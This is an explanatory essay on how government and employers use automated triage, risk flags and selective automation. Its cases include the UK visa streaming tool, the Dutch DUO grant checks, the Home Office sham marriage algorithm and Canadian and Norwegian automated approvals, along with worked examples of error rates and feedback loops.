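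Staff at one centre noticed that non-complex applications from certain visa offices often needed re-routing, so they began sending all of them straight to executive officers. The hard cases no longer had to be re-routed, but everyone else who applied at those offices was put in the slower queue, and the practice was against Home Office policy.

Re-routing also went only from junior officers to senior ones. An executive officer who opened a simple application in the complex queue could decide it quickly, but the applicant had already waited in that queue.

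An accuracy check may miss all of this. The inspectors examined 100 applications from the same day and found that the tool had misrouted only one, although they thought officers should later have re-routed three others. The error rate was far below the re-routing rate of one in seven because the inspectors were checking whether the tool had applied its criteria, and an application can meet the criteria and still be difficult to decide.

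### The visa streaming tool

The tool that this system replaced affected the decision as well as the wait. The Home Office introduced it in 2015, and by 2018 all visa applications went through it. Staff entered an application, and the tool rated it green for low risk, amber for medium or red for high. In *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, David Bolt (2017), Neal's predecessor as chief inspector, describes a series of yes/no questions that led to the rating. In *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, Bolt (2020) describes a version that added up scores for nationality, age, occupation, sponsor, travel history and reason for travel, along with a year of data on immigration abuses by similar groups of applicants.

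The rating could change for trivial reasons. Staff in Croydon recalled that when a single question temporarily disappeared from the tool, some applications that would normally have been green were rated amber. This created extra work, because amber and red applications went through what the Home Office calls enrichment, in which staff might verify documents, telephone an employer or interview a sponsor. The tool was therefore flagging people for checks outside the file as well as assigning their cases.

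The rating also affected who made the decision and how long they had. In Sheffield, junior officers decided green and amber student applications, and executive officers decided red ones. In Croydon, new officers started on green. The figures below are for visit visas in Croydon in January and February 2017, from Bolt's first inspection. The last column is based on the assumption that an officer spent all of a seven-and-a-half-hour day making decisions.

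| Rating | Applications | Refused | Target per officer per day | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.6% | 75 | 6 minutes |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.9% | 35 | 13 minutes |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.4% | 25 | 18 minutes |

Officers sometimes worked faster than the targets required. On Istanbul's busiest day in November 2016, they averaged 137 decisions each, or just over three minutes per application.

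Officers refused red applications at fourteen times the rate of green ones. The tool may have been good at identifying weak applications. But officers also had three times as long to find problems in a red application, and they may have read it more sceptically because of its colour. To tell these explanations apart, the Home Office could have hidden the rating from some officers, or given a random selection of green applications the scrutiny meant for red ones, and checked whether the refusal rates changed.

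Other evidence also suggests that the colour influenced decisions. Staff told the inspectors that it was only a guide, but when the inspectors disputed some decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them. The checking procedure also favoured agreement with the rating. Managers routinely reviewed decisions that went against it, and under later guidance an officer needed a manager's approval to grant a red application or, in most cases, to refuse a green one. An officer who followed the colour usually needed no approval. Officers with 75 green applications to decide in a day therefore had a strong reason not to look for problems in them.

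Bolt warned that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool" and that the checks took no account of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The Home Office strongly rejected the criticism. The figures for red applications partly support the Home Office, since officers granted nearly half of them. In Croydon's settlement cases, officers refused a larger share of amber applications (37.5%) than of red ones (27.8%), the opposite of what one would expect from the ratings.

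When Bolt returned in 2019, he watched an officer grant two linked red applications after examining the evidence, and was satisfied that red did not mean automatic refusal. He was less sure about green, where the grant rate for visitors from Africa was 99.5%. If an officer mistakenly granted a green application without really reading it, the applicant would not complain and, under these procedures, a manager was unlikely to find the mistake. Officers in Croydon went against the rating more than 3,600 times in those two months of 2017, and checking those decisions left the five managers there little time to check any others.

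### The challenge and what replaced the tool

The charity Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a group that brings legal cases about technology, challenged the tool in 2020. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), they argued that the tool was irrational and that it discriminated unlawfully under the Equality Act 2010, which treats nationality as part of race.

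Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* describes the feedback loop behind the charge of irrationality. If the Home Office lists a nationality as suspect, applicants of that nationality get higher risk ratings and closer scrutiny. Officers then refuse more of them, and the refusals become evidence that the nationality belongs on the list. Such a tool could look accurate in its own statistics even if the extra scrutiny caused much of the difference in refusal rates between nationalities.

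The Home Office defended the tool as merely a means of allocation, but the same statement, reproduced by the immigration law information service EIN, said that the tool indicated whether an application "might require more or less scrutiny". This was the effect the campaigners objected to. The Home Office's legal defence was stronger, because British law allows a minister to authorise closer scrutiny of some nationalities and an authorisation was in force at the time.

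No court ruled on whether that authorisation was enough. On 3 August 2020, the government's lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool "pending a redesign of the process", and it did so later that week. According to Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm*, Home Secretary Priti Patel promised a review that would cover unconscious bias. Senior managers later told Neal's inspectors that the timing was convenient because the pandemic had left them with few visa applications to process.

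Nationality was not among the four criteria that replaced the tool, but it returned in October 2021 under a new ministerial authorisation. By the end of 2022, the routing system had 41 profiles that sent applications to the complex queue. They covered 21 nationalities, and each combined nationality with another factor. One profile covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a particular visa centre. The Home Office justified it by pointing out that about 6% of the people who matched it had claimed asylum after getting a visa, though the other 94% had to join the slower queue as well.

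Refusal rates were still one of the grounds for putting a nationality on the list for closer scrutiny, so the feedback loop could continue in a weaker form. Neal concluded that the new system was, on balance, compatible with equality law. A Home Office manager told the inspectors that it influenced decisions less than the old one had. The inspectors examined 100 applications and saw no sign in 81 of them that the label had affected the decision. In the other 19, the officer had written that they had taken the label into account, which officers said was standard wording. The new label "complex" also suggests a refusal less strongly than the old label "red" did.

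### When the same score also advises

The colour on a visa file may have influenced officers without anyone intending it. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, the AI software was designed both to assign work and to advise radiologists. The trial randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, the software scored each mammogram, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

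Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The trial cannot separate the effects of the routing from those of the marks, because both were used for every woman in the AI group. The saving in work presumably came mostly from the routing, since most mammograms needed only one reader. The reason for the extra cancers found is less clear. Every mammogram in the comparison group already had two readers, so the routing did not add a reader, which suggests that the marks helped. But the routing may also have contributed, if radiologists looked harder at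 mammograms they knew the software had sent to two readers, or read better because they had fewer to get through.

Two more groups of women would have helped to separate the effects: one with the routing but no marks, and one with the marks but two readers for every mammogram. Without these groups, a hospital that adopted only the routing would have good reason to expect less work for its radiologists, but no firm evidence that they would find as many cancers.

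## Flagging people for follow-up action

A follow-up flag burdens a person as soon as staff act on it, whatever they later decide. While an applicant in a slow queue only has to wait, one flagged for checks may have to attend an interview, find documents, let an inspector into their home or go without a payment until the checks are over.

### From flag to follow-up

Typically, a system rates a case, an official reads the file to see whether the rating makes sense, and an investigator gathers new information about the person before anyone decides on the benefit, visa or marriage. Some agencies skip the file reading and go straight to the investigation. Agencies also differ in how they handle the application during the investigation. An agency may lose money to fraud if it keeps paying a benefit, but suspending the payment harms honest claimants who were flagged by mistake. A claimant whose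 payments stop for six weeks may fall behind on the rent, even if they eventually receive all the money.

The harm can last much longer than six weeks. openDemocracy's *Thousands of couples face ‘humiliating’ Home Office sham marriage checks* describes a couple in their fifties who had been together for a decade when the British Home Office accused them of planning a sham marriage. They spent years fighting the accusation, and one of them, Canadian Jeff Rose, could not work during that time. The Home Office apologised after they won at a tribunal in March 2019. Officials suspected this couple before the Home Office is known to have automated such checks, but a wrong flag from software can start the same kind of investigation.

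People the agency clears also have little to appeal against. Appeals usually concern refusals, and these people got what they applied for. The lost weeks and the home visit do not appear in the decision.

### 650 flags and 40 missed cases

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 applications, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its system flags 80% of the fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

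| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only about a quarter of this system's flags are correct. That is still more than the 7% in the earlier example of 1,000 benefit claims, because this system wrongly flags 5% of honest people rather than 21%.

An official who reads the 650 flagged files can clear many of the 490 honest applicants before anyone visits them. But the official won't catch the 40 missed frauds, because no one sends those files for review.

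Reviewers also make mistakes. If the official clears 80% of the flagged applicants who are honest and, by mistake, 10% of those who are fraudulent, the investigator receives 98 honest cases and 144 fraudulent ones. Most of these cases are fraudulent, and 392 honest people have avoided an investigation, but missed frauds have risen from 40 to 56. Reviewing flags can only take cases off the list, so it can reduce false flags but not missed frauds.

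People may still notice some of the 40. A neighbour may report a fraud, or, if caseworkers decide every application, one of them may spot a forged payslip. But a caseworker who knows the system found nothing may read the file less carefully, as visa officers may have done with green applications.

### What an agency cannot learn from its own checks

The agency in this example would not know most of the figures in the table, because it only finds out whether someone committed fraud by investigating them. After investigating all 650 people, it would know that 160 had committed fraud, so about a quarter of its flags were correct. But it would not know about the 40 frauds the system missed, so it could not tell whether the system finds 80% of fraud or 30%.

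This gap does more damage if the agency uses its results to build the next version of the system. If two groups of 5,000 applicants each contain 100 frauds, and investigators check a random 30% of the first and a random 10% of the second, they will find about 30 frauds in the first and 10 in the second. A developer who treats everyone without a recorded fraud as honest will conclude that the first group has three times as much fraud. The next model will then send investigators to that group even more often, creating the kind of feedback loop that campaigners criticised in the visa streaming tool.

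The developer could avoid this mistake by counting only the people whom investigators checked, which gives the correct rate of 2% for both groups. This works only because the investigators chose people at random within each group. Real investigators check people who look suspicious, and what looks suspicious may differ between groups.

The remedy is to check some unflagged people at random. If the agency checked 1,000 of its 9,350 unflagged applications, it would expect to find about four frauds, which implies about 37 among all 9,350. That is close to the true figure of 40, but an estimate from four cases is very uncertain. Based on the sample alone, the number could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 96, so the system might be finding anything from 63% to 94% of fraud.

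The agency would also have checked 996 honest people to learn this, about twice as many as the system wrongly flagged. It could reduce the burden by asking most people in the sample for a single document instead of visiting their homes, and by spreading the checks over several years. Random checks at least give everyone the same chance of an unnecessary check, whatever group they belong to.

### The Dutch student grant checks

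Random samples later helped auditors assess a profiling system in the Netherlands. DUO, the government agency for student finance, pays a grant to students who live away from their parents, and some students claim it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a risk profile to help decide whom to check. It commissioned an audit from Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias, which published the results in *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing bias", 2024).

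The profile was a simple set of rules with no machine learning. It gave each student points based on their type of education, their age and the distance between their address and their parents' address. An official then worked through a list for each region in order of score and chose by hand whom to check. Inspectors visited the chosen students at home. If DUO concluded that a student was misusing the grant, it demanded the money back and could add a fine.

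By DUO's own measure, the checks worked well. In random samples, 3.6% of 387 students were misusing the grant in 2014 and 3.8% of 293 in 2017. When DUO used the profile and the manual selection, it found misuse in 38.9% of checks in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019, about ten times as often.

The random sample also makes it possible to estimate how much misuse DUO missed. If 3.6% of the 248,650 recipients in 2014 misused the grant, that was about 9,000 students. DUO's home visits found 1,240 of them, or roughly one in seven. The sample contained only about 14 cases of misuse, so the true share found could plausibly be as low as one in twelve or as high as one in four.

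Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (May 2024) added data from Statistics Netherlands on where students and their parents were born. The data made it possible to follow students with a non-European migration background (those born outside Europe or with a parent born there) through each stage of the 2014 checks.

| Group of students in 2014 | Share with a non-European migration background |
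|---|---|
| All recipients of the grant | 22.0% |
| Rated high risk by the profile | 36.0% |
| Selected by officials for a check | 63.2% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 45.5% |
| Visited, misuse found | 86.3% |

The profile did not use migration background, but students in the lowest levels of vocational education and students registered close to their parents were more likely to have one. The disparity grew most afterwards, when officials chose students from the list. Among students the profile rated as high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin.

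The auditors found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. They did not investigate what caused the disparity, but pointed to the work instructions as a possible source. Officials skipped student houses, for example, and paid special attention to students registered with relatives. Gülsüm Çekiç, a lawyer quoted by DutchNews.nl (2023), said that students with ethnic minority roots are more likely to live with a brother or an aunt.

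The instructions also directed officials to students living near their parents, although the profile had already given those students extra points. Students registered at almost the same location as their parents had risk scores 3.7 times the average but were 8.3 times as likely as average to receive a visit. Algorithm Audit advised DUO not to use the same criterion at more than one stage.

Algorithm Audit concludes that the data, including the last row of the table, cannot establish that students with a non-European background misuse the grant more often. DUO checked these students much more often and so found more misuse among them, which the auditors call a magnifying glass effect. The random samples were too small to compare the groups independently.

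Heavier checking does not explain everything in the table, however. The counts imply that inspectors found misuse by about 60% of the visited students with a non-European background and 17% of the other visited students. Visiting more people in a group does not by itself raise the share of visits that find misuse. The groups may really have differed, but officials may also have chosen more obvious cases in one group than in the other, or inspectors may have judged similar homes differently. Algorithm Audit could not examine the visits.

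Inspectors' findings were sometimes wrong. According to DutchNews.nl, DUO accused 10,000 students over ten years. Of the 6,000 who appealed, 20% won, and students also won a quarter of almost 1,500 court cases. One student, Mohammed, who drove a taxi to help pay for college, said people expect a student to be "a blonde lad with blue eyes", whereas he came home late at night in his driver's suit. Wrong findings that stay on record as proven misuse also introduce errors into any data that developers use to test or build a profile. DUO upheld objections at the same rate whatever the student's origin, so the objection results give no sign that its findings were less reliable for one group.

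In 2023, journalists reported that almost all the accused students represented by a group of lawyers had a migration background. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, withdrew the profile at once and told DUO to use random checks instead, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science (2024) confirmed that the checks had involved indirect discrimination, for which the minister had apologised on behalf of the cabinet. Computable reports that the Dutch data protection authority also found the algorithm discriminatory and unlawful because DUO had no objective justification for its criteria.

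Those criteria had been public since 2012, but publishing them did little good until somebody also asked whom officials were visiting. Algorithm Audit found no evidence that parliament, the ministry, government auditors, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO about the risk of bias in the years after they were published.

### The British sham marriage tool

The Home Office has kept most of the criteria its sham marriage tool uses secret. A marriage is a sham if there is no genuine relationship and at least one partner is marrying to get around immigration rules. Since March 2015, registrars have had to refer a couple to the Home Office if either partner is a foreign national with limited or no permission to be in Britain, or cannot prove that they are exempt.

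The Home Office has used an algorithm to sort these referrals since at least April 2019, as Public Law Project's *Sham marriages and algorithmic decision making in the Home Office* (2021) revealed. Under current guidance, a green rating is a "pass" and a red rating is a "fail", which marks the couple for investigation. In Scotland and Northern Ireland, staff sort the referrals by hand using the same risk factors.

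Legal Action Group reports that the tool is a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of questions. Developers trained it on the outcomes of past cases. The Home Office's equality assessment listed eight criteria, and officials eventually disclosed three of them: the couple's age difference, the number of journeys they had made together, and any unusual behaviour the registrar had noticed. By early 2023 the tool used six criteria, but the Home Office did not explain when or why it had changed them.

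Public Law Project went to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears freedom of information appeals, to obtain the rest. It argued that knowing the criteria without their weights would do little to help anyone planning a sham marriage. The tribunal disagreed in early 2023, reasoning that couples might adapt their behaviour or their answers. The Upper Tribunal rejected the charity's challenge to that reasoning in *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024).

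#### What happens to a couple with a red rating

If an official agrees there are grounds for suspicion, the Home Office can extend the couple's notice period, the wait before they can marry, from 28 days to 70. The couple must then provide the evidence officers ask for, and an officer interviews the partners separately. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021) warns that a red rating can also put a person's immigration status at risk and lead to deportation.

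At the end of the investigation, an officer makes two assessments. The first is whether the relationship is genuine, and the Home Office has to show that a sham is more likely than not. The second is whether the couple complied with the investigation, and only this decision determines whether they can marry on their existing notice. As the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice points out, a couple in a genuine relationship can be found non-compliant and have to start again.

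The Home Office's *Marriage investigations (accessible)* (2025) softens this rule. It says officers should consider reasonable excuses and should not insist on documents that would make no difference to their view of the relationship. Officers may not make unannounced visits to test a relationship under the referral scheme, but they may still visit a home to investigate a suspected immigration offence. Palmiotto cites research describing much harsher practices, in which officials interrupted weddings to ask couples about their sex lives and raided homes to check whether couples shared a bed.

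Most investigations do not end in a finding of sham marriage. The figures openDemocracy obtained show 107,432 referrals between 2016 and 2022. Officials investigated about 15,000 of them and found 1,319 sham marriages, about 9% of those investigated. This percentage does not measure the tool's accuracy, because the figures include three years before the tool was known to be in use, and an investigation may fail to prove that a marriage is a sham even when it is. The Home Office also deported 2,211 people after referrals, more than the number of shams it found, so many investigations seem to have uncovered a different immigration offence from the one that prompted them.

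#### Differences by nationality

The tool gave a red rating to 20–25% of couples with a Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian partner, around 15% of those with a Pakistani partner and 10% of those with an Indian partner. The Home Office said that nationality is not one of the criteria, but that the combinations of criteria that lead to a red rating are more common among some nationalities. It did not regard this in itself as indirect discrimination.

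In his evidence to the tribunal, Binns explained how a model could produce such differences without using nationality. One possible cause is the feedback problem. If officials used to investigate couples with a ten-year age gap more rigorously than those with a five-year gap, a model trained on the results would treat the larger gap as more suspect than it is. A large age gap might also be a warning sign in most communities but normal among genuine couples in one small community. Since the model learns mainly from the majority, it would make more mistakes about couples from that community.

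Binns could not tell which of these biases the tool had, if any, and noted that the nationalities might differ in how often they enter sham marriages. The tribunal accepted that there would be "some indirect discrimination", but it was deciding a case about access to information, not whether the discrimination was justified.

New results may not settle the matter, because the Home Office learns little about the couples it lets through. Its staff guidance, *Marriage and civil partnership referral and investigation scheme* (2025), describes building risk profiles from recent reports from registrars, enforcement cases and refused applications. These sources all reflect earlier suspicions.

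Investigating a random sample of green cases would help show what the tool misses, but under the Immigration Act 2014 the Home Office may investigate a couple under the scheme only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a sham. This rule protects couples from arbitrary investigation. Officials could instead read a random sample of green files without knowing the rating, which would be a weaker test but would involve no investigation.

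#### When a person had to review every red rating

The equality assessment seemed to indicate that officials did not review every red rating before an investigation began. In February 2023 Public Law Project took the first step towards a court case, described in its *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*. It argued, among other things, that the Act gives the decision to investigate to the Home Secretary, who can act through officials but cannot hand the decision to an algorithm. The Home Office replied that manual review had been mandatory for every red rating since "at least the end of 2021". For more than two years before then, some couples may have faced an investigation that no official had separately considered.

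The March 2025 guidance requires a trained official to consider all the available information and decide whether there are reasonable grounds for suspicion. But the later guidance for investigators describes a "fail" as already indicating "factors raising a reasonable suspicion" about the relationship. An official who takes this description literally will start from the conclusion they are supposed to test. The Home Office could show that the review is more than a formality by publishing how many red ratings its officials reject.

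The tribunal thought the human investigation weakened the case for disclosing the criteria. In its view, the result of the investigation affects the couple, and the rating does not. Couples who have to postpone their wedding and answer questions about their relationship would probably say that the rating affects them too. Public Law Project adds that couples are not told a machine was involved.

### Recommendations from IPIC

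Another Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), flags people for follow-up and also suggests what officials should do. It selects migrants and recommends them for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*. PPC Land's *UK Home Office faces complaint over secretive immigration algorithms* (2025) lists detention, removal and denial of services among the matters IPIC covers.

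Privacy International had spent a year making freedom of information requests about IPIC. In a decision notice, the Information Commissioner, who enforces both freedom of information and data protection law, allowed the Home Office to withhold parts of the documents. On 18 August 2025, Privacy International (2025) complained to the same regulator about IPIC and a second tool used in reviewing electronic monitoring. The complaint alleges that migrants appear to face automated decisions without adequate human review and do not know enough about the tools to challenge the decisions. It draws on documents and evidence from migrants' lawyers, but its claims remain one side's allegations. Computer Weekly reports that the regulator could ban the Home Office from using the tools unlawfully if it upholds the complaint.

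The quality of human review depends partly on whether rejecting a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it. If officials could accept with one click but had to spend three minutes writing a reason for each rejection, an official who rejected 30 of 60 recommendations a day would need an extra hour and a half. Officials who were behind with their work would have a strong incentive to accept. The approval rules for the visa streaming tool created a similar incentive.

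A general allegation of inadequate review does not establish that IPIC works this way. The Information Commissioner could check by looking at the screens officials use and the instructions they follow. The Commissioner could then use records of how often officials reject a recommendation, and how long they spend on each case, to see whether any difference in effort matters in practice. If it does, the Home Office could require a short reason for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting one. Accepting would then no longer be quicker, although officials might still copy and paste their reasons.

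### What the EU's Court of Justice requires

The EU's Court of Justice has set conditions for automated flags in three cases about security, which Palmiotto brings together.

The first, Opinion 1/15 (2017), concerned a planned agreement to send Canada the records of air passengers from the EU. Software would have analysed the records before each plane landed and picked out passengers for extra checks at the border. The Court held that the agreement was incompatible with the rights to private life and data protection. Officials could have acted against passengers without any reason based on their individual circumstances, and the analysis had a significant margin of error because it applied general models to unverified data.

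The Court required the models and criteria to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, so that they pick out people under "reasonable suspicion". It also required them to be up to date and to take account of international research. Passengers must be told that the authorities have used their data, as soon as telling them would no longer endanger an investigation.

*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) applied these conditions to automated analysis of phone and internet data for signs of terrorism. The Court added that a model may not rely on sensitive data alone. It also required an "individual re-examination by non-automated means" of any positive result before the authorities take a measure that adversely affects the person.

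*Ligue des droits humains* (2022) concerned the EU's own rules on passenger records. The Court explained that reliable criteria take account of circumstances in a person's favour as well as those against them. It also required member states to give their authorities the staff and equipment for individual reviews.

It is uncertain how far the Court would apply the same standards to student grants or benefits, where the aim is less urgent but the data may be less intrusive. The DUO checks would have had trouble meeting those standards. The random samples did not consistently support using age or type of education as criteria, and the profile put students with a non-European background at a disadvantage. An official reviewed the cases before each visit, but the instructions were mainly to look for further grounds for suspicion. If officials had also looked for innocent explanations, such as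 a good reason to live with an aunt, the review might have reduced the disparity instead of increasing it.

When a case must be reviewed also depends on what counts as an adverse measure. If only a final refusal or demand for repayment counts, an agency could send investigators to all 490 honest applicants in the earlier example before anyone re-examined their cases. If a home visit or a suspended payment also counts, the review has to come first. Palmiotto argues that such follow-up can seriously affect a person's private life, which is a good reason to prefer the broader definition.

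"Reasonable suspicion" is also hard to translate into a number. In the example, a flagged applicant is about twelve times as likely to be fraudulent as the average applicant, but is still probably honest. The Court asks for reasons that connect the individual to the suspected conduct, and resembling past offenders may not be enough, however good the statistics are.

The requirement to provide enough staff is easier to quantify. If an official needs half an hour to read a flagged file properly, 650 flags take 325 hours, or nearly nine weeks of full-time work. If the agency gives that official three weeks, there are about ten minutes for each file.

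## Letting the system settle some cases and people the rest

Agencies that can't read every file properly can free staff time through selective automation, in which software decides the simplest cases alone and caseworkers decide the rest. An important choice is which decisions the software may make. Immigration authorities tend to let it only approve applications, while an employer's software may reject candidates before anyone reads their applications.

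### Systems that can only approve

The EU built this limit into ETIAS, its travel authorisation scheme, which is not yet running. *EU delays ETIAS ‘visa’ system, again* (Klurman, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the agency responsible no longer considered a 2026 launch feasible, after technical trouble with the EU's new border registration system. In October, Rowland (2026) reported in *ETIAS* that there was still no launch date.

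Software will approve applications when it finds no match. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) gives staff at a central unit 12 hours to check whether a match, such as a report of a stolen passport or an earlier overstay, fits the applicant. If it doesn't, they delete the match and the software issues the travel authorisation. If it does, or the applicant's identity remains in doubt, officials in one member state decide. They normally have to do so within 96 hours of the application, but can take longer if they ask for documents or, as a last resort, an interview.

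Officials make every refusal, but some refusals are mandatory. The European Parliament and Council require officials to refuse an application if it matches an entry ban or a report of a lost or stolen passport in the Schengen Information System, a shared database of police and border alerts. The official can check that the alert concerns this applicant, but cannot consider whether it is a good reason to refuse. When the match is with a risk indicator, the official must assess the individual and may never decide automatically because of the match.

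Another member state can also force a refusal if it supplied the data that matched. It has 60 hours to give an opinion, and a negative opinion is binding. If it does not reply in time, its opinion is treated as positive. Officials must record their reasons for granting an authorisation as well as for refusing one, which removes one incentive to prefer either answer.

Norway automates some decisions to grant citizenship. A computer system examines the data the authorities hold on each applicant, according to *Automatic processing of applications for Norwegian citizenship*, from the Norwegian Directorate of Immigration (UDI). If the data are enough to show that the applicant qualifies, the system grants citizenship, usually within three months of the applicant handing in their documents. If the system can't assess everything, or the applicant seems not to qualify, a case officer takes over.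 The system settled 37% of cases in 2025, down from 39% in 2024, according to UDI's annual report, *Årsrapport 2025*.

The share can be much higher when a decision needs fewer facts. Norway gives people who fled Ukraine collective protection, which depends mainly on whether a person belongs to the group it covers. The EU's asylum agency, EUAA (2025), reports that software processed around 90% of first-time cases and now makes all decisions on extensions.

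Canada divides the caseload between software and people, and it also divides individual cases. A visitor has to be eligible for a visa and also admissible, which involves security and criminal background checks. *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, from Canada's immigration department (IRCC), describes three models for visitor visas: one for applications from China, one for India and one for everywhere else. The models sort incoming applications and approve eligibility in some straightforward ones, but an officer still decides whether to grant the visa. The department began with Chinese and Indian applications in 2018, and IRCC (2022) announced the extension to all applications from abroad.

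A similar tool handles applications for visitor records, which let people stay longer in Canada. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, the tool automatically approves eligibility for routine applications and sends complex ones to an officer for a full review. It uses some rules that officers wrote and others that machine learning derived from past files. In routine cases, the officer makes the final decision on the visitor record but normally has no reason to reconsider eligibility.

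### How approvals affect the people left over

The Canadian department stresses that its tools never refuse an application or recommend refusal. Automatic approvals can still influence refusals, because they change the mix of cases that officers see.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 visa applicants qualify, and software approves 600 of those 900. Officers then receive the other 400 applications, of which 100 should be refused. The share of applications they see that should be refused has risen from one in ten to one in four. Officers may become warier of everyone in the pile, including the 300 who qualify.

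If that wariness raised the rate at which officers wrongly refuse qualified applicants from 2% to 5%, wrongful refusals would still fall from 18 to 15. But each qualified applicant in the officers' pile would face two and a half times the earlier risk, while the 600 people whom the software approved would face none. An overall error count would show the improvement but not the increased risk for qualified applicants whose cases went to officers.

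New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports on a study that found that automated triage shapes outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal, and that almost nobody outside the department can see how. As with the British visa streaming tool, higher refusal rates among complex files would not prove that triage shapes outcomes unless officers also reviewed some files without knowing how the software had sorted them.

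Norwegian applicants can't see how the software sorted their cases either. UDI does not notify people whose applications need a case officer, and it won't tell them why. It says being in that queue doesn't mean anything is wrong with an application. An applicant who has waited a year therefore can't tell whether the system lacked data that they could easily have supplied.

### Rejecting without reading

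Automatic approval saves a lot of work if most applicants qualify, as visitors and prospective citizens often do. But an employer with 400 applicants for one job has to reject nearly all of them. Software that could only invite strong candidates to an interview would leave the recruiter with most of the applications, so the time saving comes from letting the software reject candidates.

Suppose 40 of the 400 applicants could do the job well, and the software rejects 300 people, including 10 of those 40. The employer still has 30 suitable candidates, hires one of them and is satisfied. The other ten suitable candidates lose their chance without anyone reading their applications, and the employer has no reason to suspect it. If competitors bought the same software, it might reject the same ten people there too.

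Wrong approvals are easier to discover than wrong rejections. Border records eventually show that a visitor has overstayed, but a suitable candidate who is rejected goes to work somewhere else, and the employer doesn't learn of the mistake. As with missed fraud, checking a random sample would help, but a sample of 30 of the 300 rejected applications would include only one suitable candidate on average, and about a third of the time it would include none. The employer would need to combine samples from many vacancies before concluding that the software works well.

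A recruiter who confirms all 300 rejections with one click doesn't change much, because the recruiter has no information that would give them a reason to disagree. Palmiotto notes that the EU's data protection regulation gives recruitment without human intervention as an example of a decision with significant effects. It is less clear whether the regulation's protection also covers favourable decisions, such as an automatic grant of citizenship.

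### Dividing cases to reduce errors

Computer scientists have studied selective automation as a mathematical problem they call algorithmic triage, which is how to divide cases between a model and people so that together they make as few errors as possible. The rule is to send people the cases where the model's expected error exceeds the expected human error by the most, until people have no time for more.

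Suppose an agency has 70 easy cases and 30 hard ones. The model gets 2% of the easy cases wrong and 20% of the hard ones. Caseworkers get 5% of the easy cases wrong, perhaps because they are working quickly, and 10% of the hard ones.

| Who decides | Expected errors, 70 easy cases | Expected errors, 30 hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides all | 1.4 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| Caseworkers decide all | 3.5 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
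| Model decides easy cases, caseworkers hard ones | 1.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

The model is worse than the caseworkers overall, but letting it decide the easy cases and leaving the 30 hard ones to the caseworkers reduces total errors to 4.4, about a third fewer than if the caseworkers decided every case. If the caseworkers have time for only 20 cases, the agency should give them 20 of the hard ones, which brings the total to 5.4. If they have time for 50, they should still take only the 30 hard ones. Adding 20 easy cases would raise the total from 4.4 to 5.0, because the model is better at those.

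Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) proved in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* that, for any given model, the best possible rule sends a case to a caseworker when the model's expected error exceeds the caseworker's by more than a threshold. The threshold is zero if there are enough caseworkers. Otherwise, it rises until the number of cases sent to them matches their capacity.

When caseworkers can review only some cases, they prevent the most errors by taking those where they improve most on the model, which may not be the ones it is least sure about. Suppose that on ten applications with faded documents, the model is wrong 40% of the time and caseworkers 38%. In ten others, the applicant has explained an unusual situation in a letter, and the model is wrong 12% of the time and caseworkers 2%. If caseworkers have time for only ten, choosing by the model's uncertainty would give them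 the applications with faded documents. Reviewing those would prevent 0.2 errors on average, while reviewing the ten with letters would prevent one.

#### Why the caseworkers will look worse

Dividing the cases also distorts the performance figures. In the first example, the caseworkers' error rate was 6.5% when they decided every case. It rises to 10% once they receive only the hard cases, although they are as good as before. The model's error rate drops from 7.4% to 2% because it now decides only the easier cases.

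A manager who compares the two new figures will find that people make five times as many errors per case as the software. If the manager then gives every case to the software, total errors will rise from 4.4 to 7.4. A fair comparison requires both to judge the same cases. The agency could have the software score the hard cases without acting on its answers, and give caseworkers an occasional batch of easy ones.

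But the right division can change. If a new version of the model got only 8% of the hard cases wrong, letting it decide everything would produce 3.8 errors, fewer than the split. Since models have been improving quickly, an agency that measured its error rates a few years ago may now be giving too many cases to people or too many to the system.

### From eye photographs to visa files

In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) tested dividing cases between an algorithm and doctors. The cases were photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Doctors misjudged roughly 5.5% of the photographs, and the algorithm misjudged 4% when it judged all of them. Although the algorithm was better on average, dividing the photographs between it and doctors reduced errors further, to about 3.5%.

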